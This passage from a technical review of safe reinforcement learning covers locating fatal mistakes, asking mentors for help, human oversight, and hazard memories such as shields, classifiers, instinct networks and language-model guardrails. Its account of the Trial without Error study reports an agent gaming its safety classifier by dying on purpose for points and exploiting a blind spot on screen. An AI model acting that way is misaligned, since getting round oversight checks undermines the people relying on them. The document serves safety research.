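$$\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \hat P_k^{\Delta}, \qquad 0 \le \hat P_k^{\Delta} \le 1.$$

If the estimate falls from 0.95 before a step to 0.19 after it, that step has a factor of 0.2 and gets most of the blame. Steps that are common in accepted attempts have factors close to 1. The agent then uses the blame as a cost in an ordinary constrained learning algorithm. In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, the agent reliably learned to satisfy constraints without access to the true cost or its limit.

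Low and colleagues describe the scores as useful substitutes for the hidden cost, not as a recovery of it. As in network tomography, labels alone still cannot separate (1,4) from (2,4) if the two always occur together. Old data can also mislead a continual learner, because thousands of accepted crossings from before (2,4) became deadly would make that step look ordinary and shift the blame to other steps. The model also needs the sequence of states and actions, so after a black hole it could work only from a committed route.

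A checkpoint can narrow the search. Low and colleagues describe an attempt that is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, so the first violation must lie in steps 21 to 40. On the grid, a radio message after the fourth move would show which half of the route was fatal. More checkpoints can also speed up learning. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that with yes-or-no feedback, the reward lost while learning fell exponentially as they divided attempts into more segments. When the agent saw the total reward for each segment, more segments made little difference. Their feedback reflects the reward earned in each segment, so the finding may not carry over to a search for one fatal cell.

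### When failure comes long after the mistake

In the examples so far, the agent dies where it went wrong, but the mistake can also come earlier. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* describes a chain of states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ where both available actions lead one step further along and sₙ is a catastrophe. The log records a fatal move from sₙ₋₁ to sₙ, but blocking that move is pointless because the agent's mistake was entering s₁, after which no action could avoid the catastrophe.

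The states from s₁ to sₙ₋₁ are *dead ends*, from which failure is certain whatever the agent does. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, find them by setting up a second learning problem beside the ordinary one. Its reward is −1 for reaching a failure and 0 for everything else, with no discount. If Q*_D(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, then

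$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = p_{\text{trap}} + p_{\text{now}} + p_{\text{later}}.$$

Here p_trap is the chance that the action leads to a dead end, p_now the chance that it causes failure immediately, and p_later the chance of failing later through bad luck even with the best choices. Together they give the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking the action.

Every dead end has a value of exactly −1. If the state before s₁ also offers a completely safe action, that earlier state has a value of 0, while the action that enters s₁ has a value of −1. The fatal action is therefore the one that takes the agent from a state with a value above −1 to one with a value of −1, however many steps pass before the accident.

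Leaving other rewards out of this calculation avoids a known problem. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) shows that, with a finite penalty for dead ends, a state that leads to one can have a higher expected cost than the dead end itself. For example, if each step costs 1 and a dead end costs 100, a state whose only action has a 99.5% chance of leading to a dead end has an expected cost of 100.5, even though the agent could still reach the goal from it.

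Fatemi and colleagues use the values to limit the probability of each action, requiring π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q*_D(s,a). If an action carries at least an 80% risk, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit is weak for fatal hazards, since an agent may still choose an action 90% of the time when it carries a 10% risk of death.

Dead ends also have a value of exactly −1 only when the values are learned perfectly. In a small grid test, where the agent could wander among dead ends for a random time before dying, incompletely trained values still separated most dead ends at a threshold of −0.7. Using records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues set the red-flag threshold at −0.25. This threshold marked more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. But a patient's death after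 a flag does not prove that death had become unavoidable, and the study did not validate the method at a second hospital. An agent facing a new hazard may also have only two deaths to learn from, far fewer than the 1,509 in this study.

Ameloot's A-learning, from *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016), works backwards from accidents without estimating probabilities. It flags any action that triggers a danger signal, and then any action that leads to a state where every action already has a flag. On the chain, the flags spread back from the catastrophe until they reach the action that enters s₁. This can take many attempts. If n = 5 and each doomed attempt adds one flag, the agent needs eight attempts to flag both actions in the four dead ends and a ninth to flag the action that enters s₁. The flags are also permanent, so one unlucky outcome can rule out an action that is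 usually safe.

### Labels from simulators, investigators and fixed windows

The study that describes the chain avoids the problem by assuming that the agent receives labels identifying which action was catastrophic. It suggests that a simulator or human investigators could provide these labels.

A simulator can rerun the attempt from successively earlier points to find where failure became unavoidable. *DeFA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of language-model agents, similarly uses a model to judge whether replacing a step with a feasible correct one would have turned failure into success. On its own, this test can flag harmless moves. On the first lost route, moving right instead of up at the start could also have saved the agent, even though the move up led to (1,2), which is safe. For a hazard map, the relevant action is the last one whose replacement could still have prevented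 the failure.

Simulators are well suited to finding the point of no return for a known catastrophe, but they are less useful for new hazards. In a simulator built before (2,4) became deadly, the agent would complete both lost routes safely, and the labels would wrongly mark that cell as safe.

Accident investigators can discover causes that nobody put in a simulator. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* cites investigations of aircraft and self-driving car accidents, and suggests that investigators could ideally supply a rule covering a whole family of mistakes. Investigation is practical only if accidents are rare and leave a wreck or a log to examine.

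Language models can sometimes identify the step that caused a failure, but not yet reliably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts of failed attempts by teams of software agents. The best score was 52% on transcripts averaging 9 steps and 39% on transcripts averaging 29. A model may encode which step caused the failure even when it answers incorrectly. On the short transcripts, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one 7-billion-parameter model found the right step 48% of the time, while the model itself was right at most 14% of the time when asked.

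An error is harder to locate when its later symptoms look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run where this happened: an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, and its several failed attempts to recover looked worse than the original mistake. The paper's method passes suspicion from later steps back to the earlier ones they depend on. On a set of long, hand-made transcripts, it reached 34% accuracy, compared with 22% for the best competing method using the same 9-billion-parameter model.

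The simplest approach is to label everything within k steps of a failure as dangerous. If an agent dies on entering (2,4) by the first route and its log survives, k = 1 marks only the move from (1,4), which is correct, while k = 4 also marks the three harmless moves up the first column. On a chain with n = 5, however, the action that enters s₁ is the fifth from the end, so even k = 4 misses it, and no single k works for both cases.

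The right k also depends on how the states connect. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), which trains a danger model on this kind of label, notes that if every state can lead directly to every other, all of them count as dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that failure follows within at most H steps of reaching a dead end. Under that assumption, setting k = H + 1 always captures the action that entered the dead end, but causes more false alarms when failure comes quickly. If a damaged part can take arbitrarily long to fail, no fixed k is large enough.

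## Asking for help when a single mistake is final

Three agents were lost in proving that (2,4) was deadly. An operator with only one rover cannot map fatal hazards by trial and error like this. In what Plaut calls the "Heaven or Hell problem", an agent has two untried actions. One brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which.

The agent must get the missing information from another source. Designers can supply a list of hazards, but it will omit the ones they did not foresee. They can also give the agent an action that is always safe, such as standing still, or a *mentor*, someone it can ask before it acts.

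### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out what a mentor can achieve. In each of T rounds, the agent observes its situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do there. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving all T rounds is therefore a product:

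$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Most online learning theory adds payoffs across rounds instead of multiplying them, which hides the danger when each payoff is the probability of surviving that round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds collects 999 out of a possible 1,000, but its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per round would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

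A falling error rate is not enough to keep an agent alive either. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake carries a 1% risk of death, the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 0.004%.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, in the same situations:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

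where π^m is the mentor's policy. A mentor who survives with probability 0.99 and an agent who survives with probability 0.95 give a regret of 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero too. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality it would learn only whether it had survived, not how likely it had been to die.

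Advice also has to carry over from one situation to another. The model assumes *local generalization*: for some constant L,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the chance of survival changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

### When a few questions are enough

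Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case expected regret generally goes to 1 if its asking rate goes to zero. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof represents each situation as a point on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there, so asking for help in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so mistakes are less dangerous when the sections are narrower.

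With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 32,000 sections, the agent never asks about at least 31,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It makes roughly 484,000 wrong moves, each with an average risk of about 1 in 128,000. Its chance of survival is therefore about 2%, while the mentor always survives. The agent could have asked about every section if there were far fewer of them, and each mistake would have carried too little risk to matter if there were far more.

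This construction relies on mentors whose behaviour can become arbitrarily complicated. The positive result rules them out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. A class meets this condition if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the situations can force on the best possible learner. If the situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few points, a finite *VC dimension* is also enough. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. In either case, the regret and the asking rate go to zero.

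A rule with a single cut-off, such as "turn back if the slope is steeper than s", has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The theorem therefore covers it only if the slopes vary enough.

### Act if familiar, otherwise ask

The algorithm behind the positive result combines a learner with a distance check. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round:

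1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor gave that same action as an answer.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random now and then, to keep correcting the learner. The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, while the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. If L = 1 and the threshold is 0.001, 20 mistakes add at most 0.02 to that risk. Longer planned runs use a smaller threshold.

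Suppose only the mentor knows about the two hazards on the five-by-five grid. On the first attempt every cell is unfamiliar, so the agent asks eight times, and the mentor leads it along the bottom row and up the right-hand column. On the second attempt, the learner proposes "right" at (1,1). The mentor gave that answer there before, so the agent moves. If the learner had proposed "up", the nearest "up" answer would have been four cells away, at (5,1), and the agent would have asked again.

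The threshold has to be below one cell. Suppose the mentor has answered "right" at (1,5), which is safe, and the learner proposes "right" at (1,4). With a threshold of 1, the agent treats this as familiar, moves into (2,4) and dies. The same answer is safe in one cell and fatal in the next, so L is at least 1, and local generalization gives no guarantee at that distance. The agent has to learn each cell separately, which is feasible with 22 cells but not with millions.

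To ask fewer questions, the agent therefore needs a distance measure that reflects danger instead of position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone would mislead the agent. The agent needs to know only how far each new situation is from those it has asked about, not how to describe situations in full. Knowing these distances still amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

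### Irreversible worlds without resets

The first model considers only survival, so an agent can succeed in it without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some states are inescapable, nobody resets the agent, and the number of states can be infinite. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. If the mentor reaches Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent falls into Hell, where it is 0, the regret over T steps is T − 1. Some other definitions of regret would count that agent as a success, because every action is equally good once it is in Hell.

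The proof has three steps. The first turns a learner that sees the mentor's answer every round into one that learns from a limited number of questions. The second adds the distance check. The third shows that if an algorithm's total added risk is at most R in every environment the theory covers, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. This last step requires the algorithm to avoid catastrophe whichever outcomes count as catastrophic, so staying alive in one particular environment is not enough to ensure a high reward there.

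Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a million rounds would take about 100,000 questions in two dimensions and 530,000 in ten. The added risk of catastrophe also falls slowly. In two dimensions, a run has to be a million times longer for the main factor in that bound to shrink tenfold.

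Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They assume that the agent observes the whole state, knows which class of policies the mentor's policy belongs to, and measures distances perfectly. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

### Hazards that appear after the answer

The 2025 result also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. In the 2024 model, payoffs can change from round to round, but the mentor's policy stays fixed, which makes the guarantee much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the mentor answers "right" at (1,4) while (2,4) is still safe. When (2,4) becomes deadly, a well-informed mentor would change the answer, but the model does not allow this. If the mentor kept answering "right", both the mentor and the agent would die there, and the agent's regret would be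 zero because it did no worse than the mentor.

The guarantee becomes useful again if the change is visible in the state. If the floor at (2,4) turns red, or an operator sets a warning flag, then "(1,4) with the warning" and "(1,4) without the warning" are different situations. The mentor can answer differently in each without changing policy, and the agent asks for help because the new situation is far from the old one.

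If a cell can turn deadly without any visible change, the mentor's answers have to expire. Suppose they expire after 100 episodes and the agent passes through (1,4) in every episode. It then asks about 1% of the time, so when (2,4) turns deadly, the chance that it asks before its first fatal crossing is only about 1%. To raise that chance to 50%, it would have to ask on every second crossing. Expiry works much better for cells that the agent has not visited for a long time, because it always asks when it returns to them. In both cases, the asking rate no longer goes to zero, and the mentor has to know about the change.

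Plaut and Sarah Liaw study agents that have no mentor but can abstain from acting, and prove that caution can replace the mentor under certain conditions. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. It acts only within a trusted region around those situations, and abstains even there if its evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret per round then goes to zero. No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what acting would have done. The guarantee also assumes a fixed distribution of situations and a fixed reward function, so it does not cover a familiar cell that turns deadly.

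### Human overseers and requests for rescue

A more direct approach is to have a person stop the first mistake. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play three Atari games for about 4.5 hours each and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. A classifier trained to imitate these decisions then took over. The researchers chose simple catastrophes for Pong and Space Invaders, and none occurred. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

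An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, and it found a corner of the screen where the classifier did not recognize the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the classifier, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

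Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the time to judge one observation, times the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided the danger would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, which raises the total to 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, they estimate at least a year. This is bad news for continual learning, because the better an agent already is at avoiding a hazard, the longer a person has to watch to collect examples of it.

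People don't have to watch an agent constantly if it calls them when it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot requests a reset when a classifier estimates a chance below 50% that it can still get back to where it started. The person who resets it also labels the states it has visited as reversible or irreversible. Once the robot enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so the person can find the turning point by binary search, which takes about 17 checks for 100,000 steps. In a maze, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. Two tasks in which a robot arm could drop an object out of reach took 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps.

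These requests mostly come after the mistake, when a person can still put a dropped mug back on the table but cannot retrieve an agent from a black hole. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them and considerably delay the next request.

### Choosing the moment to ask

Researchers have recently looked for better signals than a fixed distance for deciding when to ask for help. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), ThriftyDAgger asks in novel or risky states. It treats a state as novel when several versions of the policy disagree about what to do, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

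An uncertainty signal based on disagreement can miss a sudden hazard. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a simulated drive in which the car ahead swerves right. The human expert saw that the agent needed help, but the uncertainty signal stayed below its threshold. Later, the signal triggered a call for help on a bend the agent could handle. Their method instead learns to predict when the expert would step in by comparing the agent's actions with the expert's. It improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in human takeover cost and learning efficiency. Because it learns from past interventions, it may still miss a kind of danger the expert has never had to correct.

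The timing of a takeover affects learning as well as safety. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies it as a key influence on how useful the expert's demonstrations are. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent chooses the timing, but human takeover remains as a safety backstop.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help, across 19 environments. The agents had mastered their training tasks and then faced changed ones. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

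Language models have the same difficulty. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models of early 2026, since superseded, solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask for it. A wrong guess in these tasks wastes work but destroys nothing. The models also had to explore to notice the gaps in their instructions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it could not. An agent near an unmarked hazard may not be able to explore safely before it asks. Asking does seem to be trainable, since rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database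 tasks.

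## Keeping a record of hazards outside the policy

An agent has to remember the hazards it learns about, whether from a mentor or from an accident. If the only record is in the policy's network, later training can overwrite it. The most direct protection is to keep a separate record that policy training does not change, and to check every proposed move against it.

### A table of fatal moves

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* records hazards in a table. When an action proves catastrophic, the agent adds the state and the action to the table, which then serves as its shield. The paper's algorithm, ShieldPPO, combines this table with PPO.

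Let S(s,a) be 0 if the pair (s,a) is in the table and 1 if it is not. The agent draws its action from

$$\pi^{S}(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

The numerator removes every action in the table, and the denominator scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the trained agent at (1,4) goes right with probability 0.90, up with 0.05, down with 0.04 and left, into the wall, with 0.01. After it dies at (2,4), the table contains the pair (1,4), "right". The other three probabilities add up to 0.10, so dividing each by 0.10 gives 0.5 for up, 0.4 for down and 0.1 for left. The network may still give "right" the highest probability, and later training can raise or lower that probability, but the agent will not go right from (1,4) while the entry exists.

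If the table forbids every action in a state, the denominator is zero and a default policy takes over. The default policy could do nothing, where that is possible. In a follow-up study, *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a default that picks at random among the forbidden actions. As an alternative, they suggest ranking the possible outcomes by how much harm they do.

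ShieldPPO makes three assumptions. States must be discrete, so that the agent can return to exactly the same one. Memory must be large enough to hold the fatal pairs that agents commonly encounter. The agent must also recognise a catastrophic action when it takes one, but a black hole prevents it from doing so.

The guarantee also covers only the exact state-action pairs on record. An entry for "right" at (1,4) does not stop the agent from reaching the same hazard, (2,4), by going up from (2,3). The agent could die at (2,4) four times, once from each side, without repeating a state-action pair, although three of those deaths count towards the repeated-mistake rate. An agent that knows where each move leads can avoid this by recording the cell and blocking all four moves into it after the first death.

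### Results on LavaGrid

LavaGrid, the test environment with randomly placed lava, has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible layouts. The agent cannot see the lava but receives a code that identifies the current layout, except that the rarest layouts share a single code. The designers chose this to stop agents from generalising, so that each lava tile is a separate danger to discover. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava.

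The table guarantees that ShieldPPO never repeats a recorded mistake, so its reward is the more informative result. The paper compared it with ordinary PPO, two methods that limit expected cost (constrained policy optimization, or CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian) and WCSAC, which uses CVaR to avoid risk. Each method had five runs. Only ShieldPPO reliably learned the best policy, though CPO came close. WCSAC had fewer accidents than ShieldPPO, but only because it almost never moved. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

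Ordinary PPO also mostly learned to stay still. The paper conjectures that PPO kept repeating the same mistakes, losing 1,000 points each time, and so learned that moving led to heavy penalties. ShieldPPO was penalized once for each common mistake and could then explore.

Agents can easily share a table. In a second experiment, ten agents each faced their own sequence of layouts. When they shared one table, they converged about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. In a third experiment, the goal could be in any of three corners, and each tile had a 0.5% chance of being lava. ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 at worst, while every other method ended up not moving. The table remains useful when the goal changes because moving into lava is fatal wherever the agent is heading.

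This transfer depends on the same safety rule holding for all tasks. An accident can add an entry for a hazard that appears late, such as (2,4), but no observation removes an entry. If the hazard disappears, the agent still avoids the blocked moves, so it collects no evidence that they have become safe.

The paper suggests deleting the least recently used entries to save memory, but in a continual learner this would bring forgetting back. In the test schedule described earlier, the goal is at (5,1) for one stage, and the agent's route during that stage stays well away from (3,3). The entries around (3,3) would be among the first deleted, just before the goal moves back and the agent needs them.

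### Tables, filters, classifiers and rules

A *Bloom filter* saves memory without deleting anything. It consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which turns an entry into a position in the row. To record a fatal move, the agent sets the move's k positions to 1. To check a move, it looks at that move's k positions and blocks the move if all of them are 1. A recorded move always passes this test, so the filter never misses one. A safe move can also pass if other entries happen to have set all its positions. With n entries, the chance of such a false alarm is roughly

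$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

A Bloom filter with 10,000 bits, 1,000 entries and 7 hash functions wrongly blocks about 0.8% of safe moves. A safe eight-move route then has about a 6% chance of containing at least one blocked move, and the block is permanent because the same move always maps to the same positions. If the record grows to 2,000 entries, the same filter blocks about 14% of safe moves. A single entry cannot be deleted because it can share bits with others, and clearing those bits could unblock a different fatal move.

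Neither an exact table nor a Bloom filter works if the agent never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with six scenarios, including motorway driving, merging and turning left at a junction. The agent almost never saw the same state twice, so ShieldPPO with an exact table did no better than PPO.

Shperberg and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether an action was safe. It has a fixed size and can recognise a danger that resembles an earlier one, and it beat PPO on both reward and collisions in most scenarios. But it can block safe moves and allow fatal ones, including some that the agent has already made. It is also hard to train because accidents are rare. If one action in 1,000 is fatal, a classifier that labels every action safe is right 99.9% of the time. They therefore kept safe and unsafe examples in separate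 buffers and drew equally from both.

The classifier can still forget hazards with equal draws, because training on accidents at (2,4) can change its prediction at (3,3). If the unsafe buffer is limited in size and discards its oldest examples, accidents at (3,3) eventually drop out of training. A separate classifier preserves knowledge of old hazards only if its training data continue to represent them.

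In the same driving tests, written rules did much better than the classifier. After each collision, training stopped while an expert, one of the paper's authors, watched a recording and wrote rules to prevent that type of accident. One rule forbids the agent from accelerating when that would leave it unable to stop in time if the car ahead braked. The collision rate quickly fell to almost zero. Five runs used 28 different rules in total, with 24 to 26 in each run. The expert added most of them in the first 40,000 steps and about four more later for rarer accidents.

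One of the accidents shows why experts can't write all the rules beforehand. Two other cars collided at a junction, and the impact pushed one of them into the agent's path. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules published by Mobileye, covers most of the collisions in the study but not this one.

Ten agents that shared their rules made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than ten agents with separate rules. Unlike in LavaGrid, sharing did not make them learn their tasks faster, because learning to drive well took longer than learning to avoid most crashes. Another version of PPO, with no shield and a large penalty for collisions, did worse than most of the other methods. Shperberg and colleagues argue that penalties mix safety with the values of a particular task, which makes the knowledge harder to transfer and easier to forget.

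A *hybrid* shield blocks a move if either a table or a classifier flags it. The table keeps recorded mistakes blocked even if the classifier forgets them, and the classifier covers similar moves that are missing from the table. The shield still blocks safe moves that the classifier flags by mistake. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* proposes the hybrid but does not test it.

| Storage | Can miss a recorded hazard | Can block a safe move | Covers similar hazards | Can delete one entry |
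|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | No | Only if a label is wrong | No | Yes |
| Bloom filter | No | Yes, more often as it fills | No | No |
| Classifier | Yes, and it can forget | Yes | Yes | Only by retraining |
| Table and classifier | No | Yes | Yes | In the table only |
| Written rules | Only if a rule is wrong | Only if a rule is too broad | Yes, as far as the rule reaches | Yes |

### Instinct networks

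Another approach is to train a safety network once and then freeze it. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, compare this to animal instincts, such as the way rats avoid a compound in carnivore urine without having to learn to. One network, the policy, learns each new task. A second network, the instinct, does not change during the agent's lifetime. The agent's movement is a mixture of what the two propose:

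$$a = m\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}}.$$

The instinct outputs a number m between 0 and 1. The agent's move is the policy's move multiplied by m plus the instinct's move multiplied by 1 − m. Suppose the policy's move is 0.10 to the right, the instinct's is 0.05 left and 0.05 up, and m is 0.2. The agent then moves 0.02 left and 0.04 up. The instinct supplies an alternative move, unlike a shield that only blocks moves, and it works with continuous movements.

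In the 2020 version, m has a separate value for each direction of movement, and a genetic algorithm evolves the instinct together with the policy's starting weights. The test was a flat area with four no-go zones and four possible goals that the agent could not see. While adapting to new goals, the evolved agents averaged 0.05 violations, compared with 75.9 for agents that learned from scratch. These figures exclude violations during evolution. Agents evolved without an instinct averaged only 0.03 violations but ended up much further from the goals.

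Violations rose to 8.6 when Grbic and Risi switched off the instinct, and to 33.4 when they kept the instinct but paired it with a random policy. So a good part of the hazard avoidance was in the evolved policy, which later training can still change.

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, addressed this by training an instinct to work with policies it had not evolved with. The instinct now also receives the action that the policy proposes. They first trained a policy to reach a goal on a map without hazards. Then they froze that policy, added hazards and trained the instinct with the reward

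$$r = (1 - 100h)\; m \cdot 15\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r_goal measures progress towards the goal. A step that makes progress but enters a hazard turns the gain into a loss 99 times as large. If the instinct takes full control, m is 0 and so is its reward, which discourages it from interfering when there is no danger.

The instinct then protected new policies that started from random weights. On a task where the agent had to press the right buttons, the median training run had 608 violations in 64,500 episodes, or about one per 106 episodes. Agents without an instinct had far more, even those that had already practised avoiding hazards on the first task. The protected agents moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward.

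Freezing the instinct keeps it from forgetting hazards but also from learning new ones. Both studies assume that the same states stay hazardous in every task, and both give the agent sensors that detect the hazards. If (2,4) became deadly without looking any different, the instinct would not react to it, even after many agents had died there.

### Hazard memory in language-model agents

Operators of agents built on language models often cannot retrain the underlying model, so they have to store new safety knowledge outside it. Researchers in this area use the term *guardrail* for a component that checks an agent's actions, as a shield does. *RoboSafe* (2025), for example, describes a guardrail for robots whose model the user cannot modify. The guardrail combines a long-term memory of safety experience with a short-term record of the current task, and can block an action or make the robot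 plan again.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) stores safety checks as text. For example, before an agent moves a file, a check might test whether the destination already has a file with the same name, which the move would overwrite. The system indexes each check by the action it applies to, described both in plain language and as a computer command, and retrieves checks for similar actions. Two copies of a language model maintain the memory. The first revises, merges and adds checks. The second carries them out, using software tools where necessary, and deletes any it classifies as redundant, wrong or too restrictive.

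Luo and colleagues tested this on agents operating a Linux computer. In the tests most similar to a hazard region, the attacks were actions that look harmless but do damage in the current state, as in the file example. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded, the guardrail let 5% of these attacks succeed and allowed 95.6% of normal actions. The same model with only a prompt let 20% of the attacks succeed and allowed half of the normal actions.

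A separate test on web tasks measured how much the memory contributed. Claude's accuracy was 95.6% without memory, 96.5% with a memory that was trained and then frozen, and 99.1% with one that kept updating. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 67.9%, 70.9% and 84.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from continued updating. Changing the order of experiences shifted GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about eight percentage points, compared with about one for Claude.

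Luo and colleagues also started the memory with irrelevant and redundant checks. After about four rounds on the same action, the contents had settled close to the correct checks. This shows that the system can remove useless entries, which is easier than noticing a plausible but false one. Unlike ShieldPPO, the system also risks wrongly deleting the check for an old hazard, which the guardrail would then have to derive again from its general safety criteria.

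*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulated household robots, whose own actions can create hazards. The system stores a graph of the objects in the home, their states and how they are arranged. It also stores general rules that define hazards, such as anything flammable next to a heat source, and advice for each rule on how and when to remove the danger.

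A rule triggers only when it exactly matches the graph and, for some hazards, the robot's next planned action. For example, the system instructs the robot to wipe a dusty plate only when the robot is about to put food on it, because the dust is harmless until then. A running tap can stay on during the task but must be off before the task ends. After each task, a program checks whether the robot resolved every hazard that triggered a rule. The language model then compares successes with failures and rewrites the advice.

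The test, IS-Bench, has 161 household tasks with 388 hidden risks. An 8-billion-parameter model with the memory completed 48.7% of tasks with every hazard resolved, up from 18.4% without it. It also completed slightly more tasks overall, 71.3%, up from 69.3%. Prompting the same model to reason about safety at every step raised safe completion to only 30.2% and reduced overall completion to 57.6%, because the robot became too cautious.

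The advice improved with experience. On 90 tasks set aside for testing, the rate of safe completion rose from 20.0% with the initial advice to 42.2% after the robot had practised on 60 others. At first, the robot tended to turn off the tap before the cup was full, but it learned to wait from the revised advice.

However, the system writes its hazard rules before the robot starts work, and experience changes only the advice. The robot gets better at handling hazards it can already recognise, but it does not discover new ones. A danger that the rules cannot express would get no entry, no matter how often it harmed the robot.

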